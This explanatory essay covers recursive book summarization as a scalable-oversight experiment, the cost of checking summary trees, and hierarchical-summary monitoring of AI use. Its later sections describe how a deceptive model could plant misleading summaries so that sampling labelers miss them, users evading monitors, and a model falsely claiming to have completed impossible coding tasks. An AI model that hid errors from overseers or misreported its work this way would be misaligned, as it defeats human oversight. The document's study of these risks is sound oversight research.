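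These scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 scores because *LongNovel* tests verdicts on whole summaries, and many of its false summaries contain errors deliberately inserted using a model. Even so, a checker that misjudges about one summary in six is more useful for choosing what a person should review first than for approving summaries on its own.

### When each method is the better choice

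For a novel that fits easily into a strong model's context window, putting the whole book in one prompt is a sensible default. It avoids the errors that merging introduces, and results from 2024 suggest it may help keep events in order. The most important check is that the summary properly covers the beginning and middle. Hicke and colleagues' method of matching sentences to chapters would work for this, because the checking model needs only the summary and one chapter at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model they tried on this task, with an F1 score of 88 out of 100.

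A tree is the better choice if the book does not fit in the model's context window, or if it only just fits and the model is fairly weak. A tree also makes sense when individual claims will need to be verified, because a person or a program such as VeriTrail can trace them through the intermediate summaries. The merging step should include passages from the book alongside the summaries, since this improved the results and the main drawback was longer inputs.

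A running summary suits readers who want as much detail as possible and can tolerate some confusion. It should use the largest chunks the model handles well, to limit rewrites. It is also convenient for a serial that is still coming out, because each new installment needs only one more update.

The best chunk size depends on the model and the kind of book. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* recommends trying several sizes on a few randomly chosen documents and using whichever does best. The same trial can also test putting the whole book in one prompt. If people who have already read the books judge the summaries, they will also notice missing events, which an automatic coherence score cannot detect.

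## What the experiment showed about overseeing long inputs

Wu and colleagues showed that people can improve a model's summaries of whole books without reading the books. Labelers judged summaries of passages and of short groups of summaries. People who had read the 40 test books gave higher ratings to a large model trained on those judgments than to a model trained only to imitate labelers' summaries. The imitation model had also learned from labelers who worked on one small task at a time, so all the human feedback in training was local.

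OpenAI called its book summarization project the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques." That is the company's own description, but it fits the earlier research that Wu and colleagues cite. Experiments on iterated amplification had used simple algorithmic tasks, and work on question answering had split each question only once. The book project split its texts several times and collected about 100,000 human labels. The experiment was large, but its average summary was still far worse than a human one.

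### How the need for labels grows with length

Someone who supervises whole-book summaries directly has to read each book to judge its summary properly, so each label takes more time as the books get longer. If one book takes 12 hours to read, a book ten times as long takes about 120.

With a tree, a book ten times as long as average needs about 2,200 summaries instead of 220. The model writes them, so the longer book takes more computation rather than more labeler time. Most of that computation goes into the leaves, as it does for an average book.

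The number of new labels the longer book requires depends on how well the model handles levels of the tree it was not trained on. If it handles them well, it needs no new labels. If each new level needed, say, 5,000 labels, the longer book would require 5,000 or 10,000 more, because it adds only one or two levels. In either case, the number of labels needed grows much more slowly than the length of the book.

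The best evidence that longer books need few or no new labels is that models trained only on the first subtree did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. This evidence is indirect, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how many labels books of different lengths required. Even if the number of labels stays the same, summaries of longer books may be less accurate, because every extra level gives the model another chance to drop or confuse something.

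### The cost of checking a whole tree

Feedback for training the model takes little time, but checking everything it wrote about a particular book takes much longer. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage, and an average book has about 200 of them, so reading every passage would take 500 minutes, or more than 8 hours. If checking each of the 220 summaries took another minute, the total would be 12 hours, about as long as labelers needed to read a whole book.

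The leaf passages together make up the whole book, so splitting the text makes each judgment shorter but does not reduce how much someone has to read to check everything.

Oversight takes less work because people judge only some of the tasks and rely on the model to do the others about equally well. This is enough for training, but whether it is enough for checking one summary depends on what the checker wants to find out. The table shows the chance of finding a serious mistake in the summary of a book with 200 leaves, assuming the checker picks leaf passages at random and always recognizes such a mistake.

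| Leaves checked | Reading time | Chance of finding at least one mistake if 10 summaries have one | Chance of finding it if only one summary has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 minutes | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 50 minutes | 66% | 10% |
| 50 | About 2 hours | 95% | 25% |
| 100 | About 4 hours | More than 99% | 50% |
| 200 | More than 8 hours | 100% | 100% |

If a model makes mistakes in 5 percent of its leaf summaries, a reviewer who spends two hours checking them at random will usually discover this. But if there is only one mistake, the reviewer will miss it three times out of four. Random checks are therefore a good way to measure how often a model makes mistakes, especially across many books, but a poor way to make sure that one important summary is right. To check a single summary, it is more efficient to trace its claims down the tree, although this can't reveal what the summary leaves out.

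Wu and colleagues could judge how well the whole method worked because they paid people to read the test books. For a text too long for anyone to read, they would have had only the ratings of individual tasks. These ratings were higher than the whole-book ratings, so a team relying on them alone could easily have overestimated the quality of its summaries.

The researchers measured whether local feedback improved the model, but they did not report how well a person with only the tree of summaries could judge a final summary, compared with someone who had read the book. That comparison would test more directly whether the tree helps people oversee the result.

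### What a judgment against the input guarantees

If every passage made sense by itself and every summary contained only what its input supported, the summaries of those passages would be true, and so would every summary built from them, up to the final one. In principle, people could then be sure that the final summary was accurate without anyone having read the whole book.

In practice, neither condition holds. Labelers saw only a small share of the summaries, and when they compared two, the better one could still contain a mistake. Some passages also mislead a careful reader who sees them without context. In one case, the model mistook a request for a dance for a marriage proposal. When labelers judged a summary of other summaries, they checked it only against those summaries and not the book's text, so they would accept a false statement carried up from a lower level as accurate.

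OpenAI's published summary of *Romeo and Juliet* has a mistake that could have spread this way. In the summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it to kill himself. A reader who noticed the mistake suspected it came from a speech in which Romeo tells the poison he will take it "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee." That line doesn't make clear who will drink the poison.

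If a lower-level summary contained the false claim that Romeo was planning to kill Juliet, a labeler following the rules should have accepted it. Almost anyone would catch this mistake because the play is famous, but a labeler working on an unfamiliar novel would have no reason to doubt a similar claim.

Local judgments guarantee even less about coverage, because a summary can drop a vital clue without anyone having made a mistake at that step.

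### Models that mislead

The 2021 experiment did not test a model that deliberately misled its labelers. Its model made errors because it misread passages, lacked context or merged summaries poorly, so the errors could appear anywhere in a book, whereas a deceptive model could choose where to put them.

One misleading leaf summary might be enough to make the summary of a whole book misleading. If it leaves out the only scene in which a character takes a bribe, the summaries above it can be faithful to their inputs and still present the character as honest. If the book is divided into 200 passages, a checker who reads 20 at random has a 10 percent chance of reading the one with the bribe. A model could make detection even less likely by misrepresenting an ambiguous passage, because the labeler might accept the summary even after reading the text.

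In the book project, the model that wrote the summaries being judged also wrote the lower-level summaries labelers used to judge them. A misleading model could make these summaries agree with one another, leaving labelers no contradiction to investigate.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval is enough to make a model produce mistakes that people miss, even if it has no hidden plan. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and penalize, so those that remain tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about using AI agents to do research on AI safety, but the argument applies to book summaries too. A labeler who compares two height-1 summaries can penalize a clumsy sentence, but not a false one if the input contains the same error.

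Recent models also sometimes misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI tests in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples. Those tasks differ greatly from summarizing novels, but the results are a reason not to assume that every lower-level summary is an honest attempt.

### A first experiment in recursive oversight

Some readers doubted that the book project was alignment research. In an online discussion, one commenter found it more interesting as a capabilities result, meaning that it enabled a model to do something new. A model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time had summarized whole novels, which would be useful even if it didn't help anyone supervise AI.

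A member of the project replied that it was mainly a first experiment in recursive oversight, in which people use AI help on small tasks to supervise larger ones. The fixed tree would have been a strange choice if the only goal had been good summaries, because they expected training on the whole task to produce better ones.

That advantage lasts only while people can judge the whole task. The project member compared two ways of evaluating an AI system's plan: judging whether it looks good before anyone carries it out, and measuring afterward whether it earned a high reward. If the plan is too large and complex for anyone to understand, people can only measure the reward, unless they can split up the judgment. Training would then favor plans that score well, including ones people would have rejected if they had understood them. This is the same problem as the boat that collected points without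 finishing the race, but with plans that could do much more damage.

The richer decompositions that the project member wished the team had started with would give people more ways to split up a judgment. In their example of a character missing from the first chapter's summary, the process might go like this:

1. A labeler judging a summary of chapter 2 finds that "Mr. Gray demands his money" and does not know who Mr. Gray is.
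2. The labeler asks a helper model that has read chapter 1.
3. The helper answers that he is the landlord, to whom the family owes three months' rent.
4. The labeler uses the answer to decide whether the summary explains the scene properly.

The helper could be wrong, but answering is also a small task that people can supervise. Another labeler could read chapter 1 and judge whether Mr. Gray is the landlord. Many such judgments would provide the labels for training the helper, so nobody would have to check every answer or read the rest of the book.

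In the fixed tree, a labeler sees only what the lower-level summaries include, but a helper lets them ask for the information they need to make a judgment. This would help most when facts are missing and the labeler knows to ask about them.

The commenter could see the connection to alignment if one imagined supervising AI systems that pass plans to each other in ordinary language, but thought that would be more like summarizing *Alice in Wonderland* with its pages shuffled. The comparison is useful because a novel is unusually easy to divide. Its pages are in sequence and nearby pages usually belong together, whereas a large plan may have no natural order and its parts may depend on one another in many ways.

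*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* also notes that it is hard to practice overseeing systems that outperform people while current systems are still worse than people at most things. In 2021, the model had more trouble with a long book than a human reader did. The paper therefore suggests practicing on the longest text the model can handle by itself, so that the hard part is supervising the model.

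With a model that can take in a whole novel, researchers could have the model summarize the book directly and use a tree of summaries only to help people judge the result. They could then measure how much quality is lost when the training signal comes from people who have not read the book.

### Summaries as a monitoring tool

Anthropic has used the same basic procedure to oversee how people use its AI. In October 2024, it released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company looks for misuse of that feature. The researchers say they adapted earlier work on recursive summarization.

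The aim was to find harm that is not visible in any single interaction. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but a user who makes the same request thousands of times may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A program that classifies each interaction separately can miss this pattern.

A model first summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and citations to typical interactions. The instructions describe known kinds of harm and include a request to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which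 the instructions had not specifically covered.

Anthropic staff compared a varied sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. Counting summaries with minor problems, they judged 96 percent accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98 percent complete enough. These results are encouraging, but if 4 percent of summaries are not accurate enough, a report based on 300 interactions would include about 12 such summaries.

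The reports on overall patterns are harder to test. Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figure for these reports but found them highly reliable in practice. A reviewer first reads the report and, if they agree that it points to a possible violation, reads the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because a model could cite the few interactions that support its conclusion and leave out the rest.

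This makes false alarms fairly easy to catch. It is less useful for finding harm the report missed, because the reviewer checks the originals only after the report raises a concern. Labelers had a similar difficulty with book summaries, because they couldn't tell from the lower-level summaries what was missing.

Monitoring also differs from summarizing novels because the people being monitored may try to fool the summarizer. Someone running a scam, for example, might write instructions that make it look like routine testing. Sumers and colleagues kept their exact prompt private to reduce the risk of such attacks. Apart from people known to be testing the system's defenses, the most harmful behavior they had found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

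### Splitting by expertise

Some tasks are short enough to read but require more knowledge than any one person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the 2021 method as suitable for tasks that are easy to decompose, and proposes a different method for questions that cross several fields. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not heart disease. Yin and colleagues use such judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the correct answers.

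Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that answers correctly never picks the ruled-out answer. A system that answers incorrectly picks it a third of the time on average. If the system picks ruled-out answers on 10 percent of the questions, it must therefore be wrong on about 30 percent and right on about 70 percent. In general, with K possible answers and q as the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer:

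```
estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)
```

With four answers and a q of 0.9, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 0.7.

Each of these labels contains less information than a correct answer, so researchers need more of them. For a system that is right 70 percent of the time, they need almost four times as many to get an equally precise estimate. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the resulting agents did better.

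This approach avoids one weakness of the book tree, because no specialist's judgment depends on another's summary. But it requires a fixed list of possible answers, which book summarization doesn't have. A specialist in maritime history could say that a summary describes a ship incorrectly, but that would not show how good the rest of the summary is.

### When the parts are also hard to judge

Wu and colleagues hoped their general approach would work for other tasks. Their example was writing a research report on ways to fight climate change. A model could first ask for a list of promising measures, such as reducing food waste, then ask how effective each one would be. Each question is smaller than the original task, but a person still needs judgment to answer it, and experts may disagree.

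Bowkis and colleagues see this as a serious problem for using decomposition to oversee research. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for a good answer, and "hard to supervise" if human judgment about it is systematically wrong. Summarizing a novel is fuzzy, but people who have read it can judge the summary fairly well. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

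Bowkis and colleagues point out that recursive reward modeling, debate and iterated amplification assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each small task. Even when comparing Reddit summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73 percent of pairs. Breaking a task into parts can still help if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of AI safety research.

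Their other objection is about combining the answers. Suppose ten research papers each give some evidence that a new AI system is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). Together they are strong evidence if they are independent, but all ten may be worthless if they depend on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave.

The difference can be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of scheming is 20 percent before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper cuts the odds in half. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.02 percent. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. In that case the chance of scheming is still 20 percent, so the overall chance is about 2 percent, roughly 80 times the earlier figure. Someone could check each paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far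 too confident.

Book summaries have a milder version of this problem. Three leaf summaries may all mention a proposal because the model misread a dance as a proposal in the first summary and repeated the error in the other two. A labeler at the next level could take the repetition as confirmation, although all three depend on the same mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues want new methods that account for shared errors, but they do not conclude that researchers should abandon decomposition. They suggest testing the new methods on tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for anyone else. Researchers can then use the expert's verdict to measure how much a method helps non-experts. Books would suit this test, with people who have read the book as the experts.

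Another proposal is to have an AI agent write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these outputs alone, and its success would measure how much of the research they preserved. People would have less to read and fewer overlapping results to combine.

They also propose testing deliberate deception by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could run a version of this test with the 2021 method by planting false statements in some leaf summaries and counting how many of them labelers catch at each level of the tree.
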